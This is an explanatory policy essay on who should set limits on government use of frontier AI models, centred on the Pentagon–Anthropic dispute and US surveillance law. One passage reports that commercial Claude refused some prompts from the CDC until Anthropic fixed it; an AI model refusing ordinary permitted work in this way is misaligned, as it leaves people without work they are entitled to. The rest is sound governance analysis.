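# Who should set the limits on state use of frontier AI models

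## How states use frontier AI models and who can restrict them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because that boundary moves as models improve, legislators who need a fixed threshold tend to base it on the amount of computation used in training. California's 2025 statute on frontier AI set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Most of the models that governments now want are large language models (LLMs), such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. An LLM learns patterns from enormous amounts of text and uses them to generate new text. With access to tools such as a database or a web browser, it can also act as an agent, "executing tasks without requiring ongoing user direction", as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

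Older military software mostly did one job, such as spotting vehicles in drone footage. The same LLM can draft a procurement memo and summarise intercepted phone calls with no change to the product, so buying the model does little to determine what an agency will use it for. Most restrictions therefore have to come from rules. A limit here is a rule that forbids a state body to use an AI model for some purpose, or allows that use only under certain conditions.

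State use covers any work that a government body does with a frontier AI model, and much of it is probably office work. The United States Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) reported that more than 1.3 million of its employees had written tens of millions of prompts in five months. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, quoted that figure in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and objected that the department, in announcing its latest AI contracts, gave only usage counts as evidence of success. The dispute over limits is about intelligence and military operations, which are a smaller and more secret part of state use.

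### What agencies do with the models

Intelligence agencies collect far more speech and text than their staff can review. An LLM can translate an intercepted conversation, summarise it and pick out the passages an analyst should check. Few details of this work are public, but the terms that governed the Pentagon's use of Claude in January 2026 give some indication of its scope. According to the California district court, they permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, certain kinds of intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations.

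Because models can work with messy material, they can also link records about a person. Phone location data, purchases, social media posts and travel bookings sit in separate databases, in different formats and under variant spellings of a name. An analyst can assemble them into a profile of one suspect, but a model could do it for a whole city. This is why people worry about mass surveillance, which means collecting or analysing data about many people without individual suspicion of each. In July 2026, Senator Warren wrote that the Pentagon regularly acquires vast commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data, and she asked Hegseth whether it uses AI to analyse them.

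Targeting means finding, selecting and approving people or objects for attack. The American military does much of this work with the Maven Smart System, a software platform from Palantir. Maven is not itself a frontier model, though it can contain one. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the platform gathers enemy positions from radar, satellite and drone imagery, and electronic communications, and combines them into one picture of the battlefield. It then identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and generates courses of action for that unit, including the direction of attack and choice of munitions. In practice, then, proposing targets and planning operations overlap. Planning also includes more routine matters, such as the weapons maintenance and supply lines mentioned in an Associated Press story in The Commercial Dispatch.

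CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, ten times as many as they could have struck before they had it. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the House Armed Services Committee that the total after some weeks was more than 13,000, and credited Maven and a companion data platform.

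It is hard to establish how much of this a frontier model did. In a sworn statement to a federal court, quoted by Common Dreams, Stanley said that a Grok model inside Maven "enabled" strikes on 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. The lawsuit was over xAI's gas turbines, and evidence of Grok's military value presumably helped the company. eWeek reports that Claude previously had the same role, and that the filing did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions on its own. None of the figures separates the language model's contribution from that of the surrounding software.

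Human approval is still part of the process, but speed makes it harder. Former officials told O'Connor (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026) that the systems had largely performed as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

### How a model reaches an agency

Whether anyone outside an agency can see or stop a use depends heavily on how the agency got the model.

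The simplest way for a government agency to get a frontier model is to contract directly with the developer. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can monitor requests and block some of them as they arrive. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. A direct contract does not guarantee that the developer can monitor requests, because the agency may insist on running the model elsewhere.

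For secret work, the government requires the model to run inside a network it controls, hosted by a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies that agreed in May 2026 to supply such networks: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle, the chipmaker NVIDIA, and the model developers Google, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI. The networks are labeled Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains that Level 6 holds information classified up to secret.

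A developer may be unable to see how a government uses its model after deployment. The California district court accepted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts to Claude and cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model. The government version of Claude includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The company also cannot secretly introduce a changed version, because the Pentagon and the cloud providers test each new model before the department approves it for use.

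Many agencies get the model through an integrator, a contractor that builds it into a larger product. Anthropic partnered with Palantir in late 2024 to bring Claude to intelligence and defence agencies on Amazon's cloud, as Wei and Shu (2026) recount in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*. The developer's terms then reach the agency through the integrator, and any news of what the agency is doing reaches the developer the same way. When an Anthropic executive had a question about Claude's part in a military operation, the executive asked a software vendor. The integrator may know much more than the developer about the agency's use of the model, at least where the integrator's own staff support the system.

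Finally, an agency can download a model whose developer has published the weights, the numbers that encode what the model learned in training. It can then run the model on its own machines for as long as it likes. The developer can't see or stop what the agency does with the model, so any licence terms depend on the agency's good faith. Among the Pentagon's eight suppliers, Reflection comes closest to this route. The broadcaster DW describes it as a startup making open-source AI, but it had not yet released a model to the public when Warren wrote in July.

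| Route | Who can see the use | Who can stop it while it is under way |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contract, on the developer's servers | The agency and the developer | Either of them |
| Cloud platform inside a classified network | The agency; the cloud provider as far as the agency allows | The agency; in principle the cloud provider, by cutting off the service |
| Integrator | The agency; the integrator where it supports the system | The agency; in principle the integrator, by disconnecting the model |
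| Downloaded open weights | The agency | The agency |

A developer that cannot switch off a deployed model still has some influence over its use. Wei and Shu, who argue for state control, note that the developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, and that the model will still refuse them on a classified network. The developer can also withhold the next version, and the threat of this alone will put pressure on an agency that has built its routines around one model. Their argument is conceptual and offers no measurements, but it explains why a defence ministry might object to a supplier's restrictions even when the supplier cannot enforce them. They propose that states make models interchangeable and keep control of the logs, task routing and final approval.

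*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical control, the ability to monitor or stop a system, from institutional control, which requires identifiable people with the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. On a classified network, the Pentagon has almost sole technical control. Congress has the authority to legislate but may lack the information. Warren wrote that the Pentagon had given Congress no details of the May contracts except that they permit "lawful operational use".

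### Three sources of limits

A company can set contractual limits on what customers do with its models through its usage policy. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The California district court called the policy "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic could neither monitor nor block the Pentagon's use of its models.

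The executive can also restrict itself. The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department decides what counts as appropriate, and Warren asked Hegseth how it makes that decision and whether he planned to change the directive.

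Congress can restrict how the government uses AI models by passing a statute. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the government generally needs an order from a special court before it wiretaps someone inside the United States to gather foreign intelligence, whatever software it later uses on the recordings. By contrast, as Warren noted, no American law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war.

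### Which rule prevails, and what courts can do

American law ranks these instruments, with the Constitution first, followed by statutes passed by Congress, executive orders through which a president instructs agencies, and directives that a department issues to its own staff. Where two conflict, the higher one prevails. This ranking is harder to apply to military matters because the Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief, and presidents have argued that some statutes intrude on a power Congress cannot take away. Contracts are outside the ranking. A contract binds only its parties and cannot permit what the law forbids, but the parties can agree to stricter limits than the law sets, as in a usage policy.

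Courts have the most power over higher-ranking legal instruments. They can refuse to apply a statute that violates the Constitution. They can block an executive order that rests on neither a statute nor the Constitution, as the Supreme Court did in 1952 with President Truman's order to seize the country's steel mills. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, they can set aside a department's action if it is arbitrary, exceeds the powers Congress granted or skips a required procedure.

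Courts can do much less when the executive disregards a limit it set itself. Executive orders usually state that they create no enforceable rights, and judges seldom enforce a department's internal policy on behalf of outsiders. If an agency breaches a supplier's usage policy, the supplier can sue, usually for money. A person whose records the agency analysed in breach of that policy ordinarily has no claim under the contract because they were not a party to it.

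Even a low-ranking legal instrument can have wide effects. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued a memorandum ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the government use a model for any purpose that existing law permits. The memorandum changed no statute, but it required officials to stop accepting company limits stricter than the law.

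### The question

Anthropic would not accept the clause without exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 Hegseth responded by designating the company a supply chain risk. This is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, and it excludes the product from defence procurement. In August the California district court ruled the government's measures unlawful, but in September a divided appeals panel in Washington upheld the exclusion under a different statute (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

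The government treated the dispute as a question of authority. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that military authority and operational control belong to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. The two sides were partly arguing about different things. At a meeting in February, Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that their concerns were "understandable" but that no vendor would hold a veto over his department. Two days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

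What limits a state should face in using AI models is a separate question from who may set them, whether the company that sells the model, the executive that uses it, or the legislature. A voter could believe that no machine should choose whom to kill and still object to a software company imposing that rule on an elected government. Another could find Anthropic's two exceptions too strict and want Congress, rather than a defence secretary, to loosen them.

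## What makes a limit legitimate, accountable and durable

Arguments about who should set limits tend to mix complaints about legitimacy, accountability and durability. Someone who says a software company shouldn't instruct generals may mean that it has no right to, that nobody can punish it for a mistake, or that it could change its mind next year. A limit can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another.

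### The right to decide

A body is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to make a decision, whatever people think of it. In the sociological sense, which goes back to Max Weber, legitimacy means that people accept the body's decisions as binding, so a popular dictator can be legitimate in this sense without having the right to decide.

Companies, the executive and Congress all have some normative claim to set the limits. A company has a seller's ordinary right to choose its terms, and Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) notes that usage restrictions on technology are extremely common. The executive's claim is much stronger than a customer's, because voters elect the commander-in-chief, the Senate confirms the defense secretary, and both officials bear responsibility when an operation fails. The Constitution gives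 Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces, and Congress also includes the president's opponents.

The source of a limit needs to be judged separately from its content, though people easily approve of a rule-maker because they like the rule.

### Whom the public wants to decide

Americans agree unusually widely on what the limits should be, but much less on who should set them. In a March 2026 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, 93% said a human should make the final decision on any strike that could kill people.

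Pollsters asked them some version of that second question in five surveys within about two weeks. YouGov (2026) ran one for The Economist, and Change Research reported another in *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). The campaign group Demand Progress published a third, by Data for Progress (2026). Morning Consult did the fieldwork for the other two, *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, and *National Tracking Poll* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

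| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | 1,976 adults, February 25 | May companies restrict how others use their technology, or must they give the military full access? | Restrict 53%, full access 29% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 2,200 adults, March 6–8 | What should the government do if a company refuses to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons? | Negotiate 41%, ban the company 16%, require it to comply 12%, not sure 31% |
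| Data for Progress | 1,251 likely voters, March 6–8 | Should the government be able to compel "unrestricted access" to AI technology? | For military operations: yes 39%, no 53%. For analysing citizens' personal data: yes 29%, no 66% |
| YouGov | 1,563 adult citizens, March 6–9 | Should companies be able to restrict military use, or may the military use AI tools "any way it wants"? | Companies 44%, military 25%, not sure 32% |
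| Change Research | 1,541 registered voters, March 8–12 | What should happen if a company does not want the military to use its software for certain purposes? | Company decides 42%, the two compromise 23%, military may use it anyway 17% |

In every poll that set companies against the military, more respondents sided with the companies, but the wording favored them. The Pentagon was asking for any lawful use, as YouGov acknowledged in its write-up, and that is easier to defend than use in "any way it wants". Opinion also split by party, with Democrats siding with the companies by 64% to 10% and Republicans with the military by 47% to 24%, so acceptance might well shift under a president of the other party. Acceptance also depends on the use. In the Data for Progress survey, 55% of Republicans would let the government compel access for military operations, while 52% opposed it for citizens'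 personal data.

These opinions are probably not firmly held. More than half of ITIF's respondents had heard little or nothing about the Anthropic dispute. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,397 adults that used random telephone dialling, found a 45% to 44% split on military use of AI in surveillance "for security purposes". Americans for Responsible Innovation asked instead about the government continuously tracking citizens' communications and movements, and 62% opposed it. Opinion also shifted when a question mentioned foreign competition. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), Gallup found that 48% of Americans opposed developing AI weapons and 39% supported it, but the balance changed when the question supposed that another country was building them.

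None of the questions in the table offered Congress as an answer, but Change Research respondents who chose "something else" often called for congressional oversight. The closest test of a statutory limit is a Data for Progress question on renewing the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Only 12% wanted Congress to renew it unchanged, 37% wanted it to add restrictions on buying personal data, and another 37% opposed renewal. These answers suggest that people want legal limits, but they don't seem to have much faith in the people who would write them. An AP-NORC poll in October, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), found little confidence in either party to manage AI.

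### Who has to answer for a decision

Most political argument uses the word "accountability" vaguely, and Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, compares it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences can be as informal as a ruined reputation, but they must be possible. Publishing information does not meet this definition by itself, because it obliges nobody to examine the information or act on it.

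Democratic accountability, as the term applies here, also requires the forum to represent the public. Companies do poorly on this. When Amodei defended Anthropic's two exceptions in statements and interviews, he chose to do so, and his audience could not call him back for questions. Anthropic answers to its board, and to a court if it breaks a contract, but neither represents the people whose records an agency might analyse. Bovens's later article *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. A candid and careful company could have the virtue without the mechanism.

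The executive can be held accountable, at least on paper. Congress can summon a defense secretary, cut the department's budget and, in the extreme case, impeach. The president also faces the voters, which no AI executive does. But a committee can't ask about a use it has never heard of, which was Warren's complaint about the Pentagon's May contracts. Legislators answer to voters, who know even less about classified work.

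Bovens also describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell whom to hold responsible. AI makes this worse, because a strike might involve a developer, a cloud provider, an integrator, an analyst who wrote the prompt and a commander who approved the result. A limit can help by naming the official who must approve any exception. But a name on a record provides only what Rosenbacke and colleagues call answerability. They argue that it becomes accountability when an explanation can lead to correction or sanction.

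### Power that nobody has used yet

Bovens's forums mostly examine what an actor has already done, whereas the philosopher Philip Pettit is concerned with what a powerful actor could do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains, Pettit holds that people are free to the extent that nobody has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". The standard example of domination, or being subject to such a capacity, is a slave with a kind master. The slave is unfree even if the master never uses the whip, because the master could use it at any time.

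"Arbitrary" here means uncontrolled, rather than random or unjust. On one version of the theory, effective and publicly known rules provide the control. On another, the people affected must share in that control. Either version allows officials discretion, so long as they must answer for how their use of it serves publicly understood ends. Some critics think the idea is an obscure way of talking about how safe people are from interference. Pettit replies that a slave whose master had an exceptionally kind disposition would be quite safe from interference but would still have a master.

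An agency that holds the location records of a whole city may decide not to run a model over them. If it alone can reverse that decision, residents depend on its goodwill, as they would under a kind master. A company's usage policy adds a second decision-maker that could block the use, but this helps less than one might hope, because residents control neither the agency nor the company and must trust the goodwill of both.

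The idea of domination also supports the government's case against the company. Hegseth's objection to a vendor's veto is close to Pettit's argument, because a department that has built its operations around one model has to keep the supplier content, and voters cannot remove the supplier. The problem is worse the more the department needs that model. The Encyclopedia gives two remedies for domination: curbing the power and reducing dependence on it. A department that can switch between several developers has reduced its dependence. A company can make the same complaint about an executive branch that punishes it for refusing terms, unless a court can review the punishment.

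### Four questions about durability

Durability is how hard a limit is to remove. It breaks down into four questions:

- Who can remove the limit?
- How fast can they do it?
- What would it cost them?
- Would the public notice?

A limit can end without being repealed. If government lawyers read "mass surveillance" so narrowly that no programme fits the description, the limit no longer restricts anything, even though its text is unchanged. The question about public notice therefore has to cover changes in interpretation as well as wording.

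Rosenbacke and colleagues, writing about control inside AI laboratories, treat publication, contract and law as successive steps, with law as the step that makes an arrangement last. This seems right for limits on the state too, but it is a prediction, and the history of American surveillance is a better test of it than any argument from first principles.

### One sentence in four places

The sentence "this model shall not be used for mass surveillance of citizens" could appear in a supplier's contract, a Pentagon directive, an act of Congress or the Constitution. The wording is the same in each case, so any difference in the scores comes from the type of instrument. The scores are rough judgments about the United States.

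| | Contract | Directive | Statute | Constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to decide | Weak: a seller can set terms only for its own product | Moderate: an elected president's appointee decides alone | Strong: an elected body decides by vote | Strongest: Congress and the states must agree |
| Public acceptance | Moderate: more support than opposition, split by party | Probably weak: 26% trust the government to use AI surveillance tools without abuse | Probably strong, on thin evidence | Unknown |
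| Democratic accountability | Weak: no forum represents the public | Moderate: Congress can ask, if it knows | Strong: recorded votes and elections | Strong for adoption; weaker for the judges who interpret it |
| Protection against domination | Weak: depends on the company's goodwill | Weak: the department controls its own limit | Strong, if someone outside the executive can check compliance | Strong, on the same condition |
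| Who can remove it | The two parties together; the agency alone, by changing supplier | The secretary or the president | Both houses and the president, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto | Two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states |
| How fast | Days, if another model is ready | A day | Usually months or years | Usually years |
| At what cost | A lost contract, or the trouble of switching | Little | A public fight, usually with 60 votes needed in the Senate | A national campaign |
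| Would the public notice? | Only if one side objects | Perhaps not, if the new directive is secret | Yes for repeal, not for a secret reinterpretation | Yes for an amendment, not for a secret reinterpretation |

The 26% figure comes from the Americans for Responsible Innovation poll. It measures trust in the government's conduct, which is only a proxy for acceptance of a directive.

The contract scores poorly on public notice because the two sides can amend it in private. Anthropic's terms received so much publicity because the company refused to give them up. Had it agreed, neither side would have had much reason to announce the change.

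The instruments also differ in reach. A contract covers one company's model, and the agency can do the same surveillance with another. A Pentagon directive does not bind the FBI. A statute can cover every federal agency and every model, provided Congress does not limit it to a particular model. A constitutional amendment about a particular model would probably be outdated by the time it was ratified. The fastest ratification in American history, of the 1971 amendment that lowered the voting age, took about 100 days, and most have taken far longer. Drafters would therefore have to write a general principle and leave judges to work out what it covers, and five of the nine Supreme Court justices could later narrow it in a single ruling.

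A better instrument does not fix flawed wording, either. The sentence protects only citizens, so all four versions leave a foreign student in Chicago unprotected.

The statute and the amendment are hard to adopt for the same reason they are durable. A company can write the same limit into its next contract, while Congress may take years to act on it and the states may never ratify an amendment. This is the best practical argument for company limits, but it supports them only as an interim measure.

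### Limits that lapse and limits that do not

A limit on state use of a model is a rights limit if it would still make sense when the model never made a mistake. Such a limit rests on what a state may not do to people. A reliability limit exists only because the model cannot yet do something safely, so it lapses once the model can.

Anthropic has reasons for both of its exceptions that better models would not remove. Better models would settle the company's doubts about the reliability of autonomous weapons. But in remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026), Amodei also worried about who would oversee an army of drones with no human soldiers deciding whom to shoot, and better models would not resolve that. His case against mass surveillance, in a statement quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), appealed to democratic values as well as to gaps in the law, and more accurate models would if anything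 strengthen it.

Setting a reliability limit requires knowledge that is split between the developer, which knows how the model fails in testing, and the military, which knows about jammed signals, decoys and its own trials, some of them secret. Even with complete knowledge, someone would have to decide how many errors to accept, and compared with what. If tired soldiers misidentify more targets than the model does, refusing to use the model would also lead to deaths. That decision belongs with those who must answer for military operations, which favours the executive, within whatever bounds Congress sets. The developer should supply the evidence and decline to sell what it believes is unsafe.

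Someone also has to declare that the limit has lapsed, and an outside tester with access to both sides' results would be better than the company or the department alone. The company would have the veto that Hegseth objected to, and the department would be judging its own work. The public may be open to an outside tester. When ITIF asked whom people trusted on AI decisions, an independent scientific or ethics board came first, though with only 22%, while the military and AI companies had 14% each.

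A developer's expertise covers less of the question when a limit protects rights. The developer can tell legislators that linking a whole city's records has become cheap, which they may not know. But whether the state may do it is for the people in those records to decide through the legislature and the courts, and an engineer at Anthropic has no more say in it than any other citizen.

The two kinds are hard to tell apart in polls. Three-quarters of ITIF's respondents said AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight, and "yet" suggests they might accept its use without oversight if it became more reliable. But when Quinnipiac asked people to imagine an AI tool that had proved more accurate than humans at reading medical scans, 81% still wanted a human involved. Some may have thought a human and the AI together would catch more than the AI alone.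 Others probably want a person involved however accurate the AI is, and they might feel the same about weapons.

### Two hard cases

Suppose the law lets an intelligence unit use a model to build files on everyone who attended a lawful protest, and only the developer's usage policy prevents it. Most people would call that policy a good limit, even though nobody elected the company that set it. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders describe the Anthropic dispute as, on the surface, "a normal market give and take", in which companies decide whether to meet the Pentagon's requirements and the Pentagon decides whom to buy from. A company needs no public mandate to turn down a job. But if its model became indispensable, or if every developer adopted the same policy, the refusal would work much like a law, and voters could not remove the people who made it.

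The government also has an argument that doesn't depend on monopoly. A commander who plans around a capability needs to know it will be available, and one supplier's scruples are hard to predict from another's. Someone who welcomes the ban on protest files might still object if a developer barred its model from work on arms shipments to an ally it dislikes. That person supports the particular rule rather than the company's authority to set it. One Republican in the Change Research survey compared Anthropic to a maker of forks telling customers not to use them right-handed. The comparison understates how much harm a model can do, but it captures the problem of a seller governing its customers. The company is entitled to refuse, but the protesters should not have to rely on its refusal. In *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) conclude that the public needs new legal restrictions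 if it finds a military use unacceptable.

Suppose Congress forbids the military to use AI at any stage of targeting, including software that checks proposed targets against maps of hospitals and schools. Suppose the software works, and civilians die because the military can't use it. Congress is an excellent source for the limit, but the limit does harm, and its durability prolongs that harm. The department should still obey the statute while arguing for repeal. Congress's right to decide would be worth very little if it covered only good decisions, and an executive that could ignore any statute it thought harmful would be restrained only by its own judgment, like the kind master. Congress can reduce the damage from such mistakes by giving reliability limits an expiry date, which forces it to look at new evidence.

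A statute can be illegitimate even if the legislature passed it properly. For example, a law that shielded the governing party's supporters from AI surveillance but left everyone else open to it would undermine the equality among voters that gives a legislature its authority. Constitutional courts exist partly to strike down such laws. The European Court of Human Rights also requires surveillance laws in general to be public, foreseeable and equipped with safeguards against abuse.

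## What "any lawful use" allows in surveillance

An "any lawful use" clause prohibits only what the law prohibits. An agency that needs a warrant to read someone's email still needs one if a model does the reading. But if no law forbids a practice, the supplier has agreed to it in advance. American surveillance law mostly regulates how an agency obtains data. It has far fewer rules about what the agency may do with data it already holds, and agencies want language models for working with that data.

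### Records that other companies hold

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and police looking for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant before they search. These limits apply only to acts that count as searches, and the Supreme Court has held that obtaining a customer's records from a business is generally not a search. *United States v. Miller* (1976) concerned cheques and deposit slips at a bank, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) concerned the numbers a man had dialled from his home telephone. The Court reasoned that customers who voluntarily give information to a company take the risk that the company will pass it to the government. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. Congress later required some legal process, though less than a warrant, for bank records (1978) and dialled numbers (1986).

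In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Court made an exception. Police investigating a string of shop robberies had ordered a phone company, without a warrant, to hand over seven days of records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had connected to. The majority held that this was a search. It reasoned that a log of someone's movements reveals far more than a list of phone numbers, and that nobody really chooses to share the log, because the phone creates it automatically. The ruling covered a week or more of data and did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period is also a search.

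The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) closed that gap in June. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police got a geofence warrant, which made Google check its records for every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime. Google first produced anonymous data on 19 users, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that two hours was too short to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to switch on Google's location service. Five justices rejected both arguments. A sixth, Neil Gorsuch, reached the same result because he regarded the location data as Chatrie's property. When police make a company hand over phone location records, it now counts as a search, however short the period. The Court left a lower court to decide whether this warrant was valid.

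It is unclear how far the ruling extends to other data. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, wrote that Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments still fall "squarely within the third-party doctrine", even though they can reveal as much about a person as location does. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, read the majority more broadly and think the Constitution now protects any sensitive data that people leave with a digital service without wanting the company to use it. The majority did compare location records to emails, photographs and calendars, which supports their reading, but it ruled only on location. The case also concerned an ordinary robbery, and in *Carpenter* the Court had expressly declined to address collection for foreign affairs and national security, which is most of what intelligence agencies do.

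### Data the government buys

Police compelled the companies to hand over the records in both location cases. As Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* points out, neither ruling settled what happens when an agency buys the same kind of data.

A weather or prayer app can record a phone's location along with its advertising ID, a number that lets marketers recognise the device. The app's owner sells the records to a data broker, which resells them to anyone who pays. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 stops phone and internet companies from giving customer records directly to the government without legal process, but it doesn't cover most brokers. *End-Running Warrants*, a law review article, concludes that the government breaks no existing statute when it buys the data without a warrant. It reports that the Department of Homeland Security had spent millions of dollars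 with two brokers since 2017, and that the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration bought from one of them, Venntel. Venntel's parent company claims to have location data on more than 150 million devices.

According to Tokson (2024), in *Government Purchases of Private Data*, some agencies have concluded that the Fourth Amendment regulates these purchases, but most treat buying data as a valid way around it. Laperruque and Ringrose note that Immigration and Customs Enforcement has argued that the Fourth Amendment is no obstacle because the data comes with advertising IDs rather than phone numbers. Those IDs offer little protection, because the addresses where a phone spends its nights and working days identify its owner fairly well.

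A panel commissioned by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, found that agencies were acquiring more and more commercial data, including location data, without knowing how much they had, what types they had or what they were doing with it. ODNI declassified the panel's report in June 2023 after the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, requested it. According to EPIC's *ODNI Releases Partially Declassified Report on Data Purchases* (2023), the panel also found that the agencies had no common position on what *Carpenter* required of them. Disclosure has improved since then. ODNI published its first report on commercial data in September 2026, with statistics on purchases of sensitive data, but Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, objects that federal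 law enforcement still has nothing comparable.

Policy can change quickly here because no statute fixes it. In March 2026 Senator Ron Wyden asked Kash Patel, the FBI director, to commit to not buying Americans' location data. According to FedScoop (2026), Patel answered that the bureau "uses all tools" and buys commercial information consistent with the Constitution and the 1986 Act. He did not explicitly mention location data, but The Washington Times (2026) reported his answer as confirmation that the bureau buys it, and as a reversal of what his predecessor had told Congress in 2023. Wyden (2026) told the Senate, in *Wyden Calls on Senate to Reform Mass Surveillance*, that the nominee to run the National Security Agency (NSA) also would not commit to that agency's past policy against buying such data.

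Senator Tom Cotton defended the purchases at the same hearing, and there is a reasonable case for them. Advertisers and foreign intelligence services can buy the data, so a ban on American agencies alone would leave it on sale to everyone else. But an advertiser can't arrest or deport anyone. Laperruque and Ringrose add that if people don't forfeit their privacy by using a phone, it makes little sense that they should lose it because the government paid a middleman. They may well win that argument in court eventually, though Gorsuch's property approach might not help them. He relied on Google's promise that the data was the user's to edit, export and delete, and brokers rarely make such a promise to the people whose location data they obtain.

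### Collection abroad and the word "collected"

Much foreign intelligence work takes place outside any statute. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981 and later presidents amended, governs what agencies gather abroad. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act covers most wiretapping inside the United States and any surveillance that targets an American overseas. But the NSA generally needs no court order to intercept a foreign cable if it isn't targeting a particular American. Americans' messages travel through foreign cables and sit on foreign servers, so the agency picks up some of them anyway.

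The order does protect "United States persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents. Agencies may collect, keep and share information about them only under procedures that the attorney general approves, and only in listed categories. One category is publicly available information. The procedures are executive rules that a president can rewrite.

They also depend on what an agency means by collecting. Under a 1982 Pentagon regulation, an intelligence unit had collected information only once an employee received it for use, and electronic data counted only once it had been "processed into intelligible form". The NSA's 2011 rules, declassified in 2013, defined collection as deliberately selecting communications for further processing. On those definitions, an agency could store a huge number of messages and truthfully deny having collected most of them. James Clapper, then director of national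 intelligence, defended this usage on NBC in 2013 by comparing the data to a library, where collection would mean taking a book off the shelf and reading it.

Clapper's library comparison worked fairly well when only people could read. If a model reads the whole library and gives an analyst twenty books, a government lawyer could argue that the agency collected only twenty. The Pentagon partly closed this gap in 2016, when a new manual defined information as collected on receipt, whether or not anyone keeps it. The manual still excludes material that an employee views online without copying or using it. A stricter definition of collection also does not limit analysis of data that an agency collected lawfully.

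### What happens when analysis is cheap

Amodei put the general worry to the Pentagon in an email that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted: AI changes surveillance of Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Faiza Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, likewise warns that commercial language models give the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool that it could turn on Americans. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

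1. Much of surveillance law assumed that analysing data about people was slow and expensive.
2. Language models make it fast and cheap.
3. So a series of acts, each of them lawful, can now add up to the kind of surveillance that the law's authors wanted to prevent.

Judges have accepted something close to the claim about cost. In a 2012 case about a GPS tracker on a car, Justice Alito wrote that following a suspect for a long time used to be "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", and the majorities in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* both relied on the point. But that point concerns the cost of watching someone, not of analysing the results. A 1989 case offers better support. In it, the Supreme Court refused to make the FBI release a man's criminal record, even though each entry might be public in some courthouse. The Court reasoned that scattered paper files had a "practical obscurity"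 that a computerised summary destroys. However, it was interpreting a law on public access to government records, and it has not turned that idea into a general limit on surveillance.

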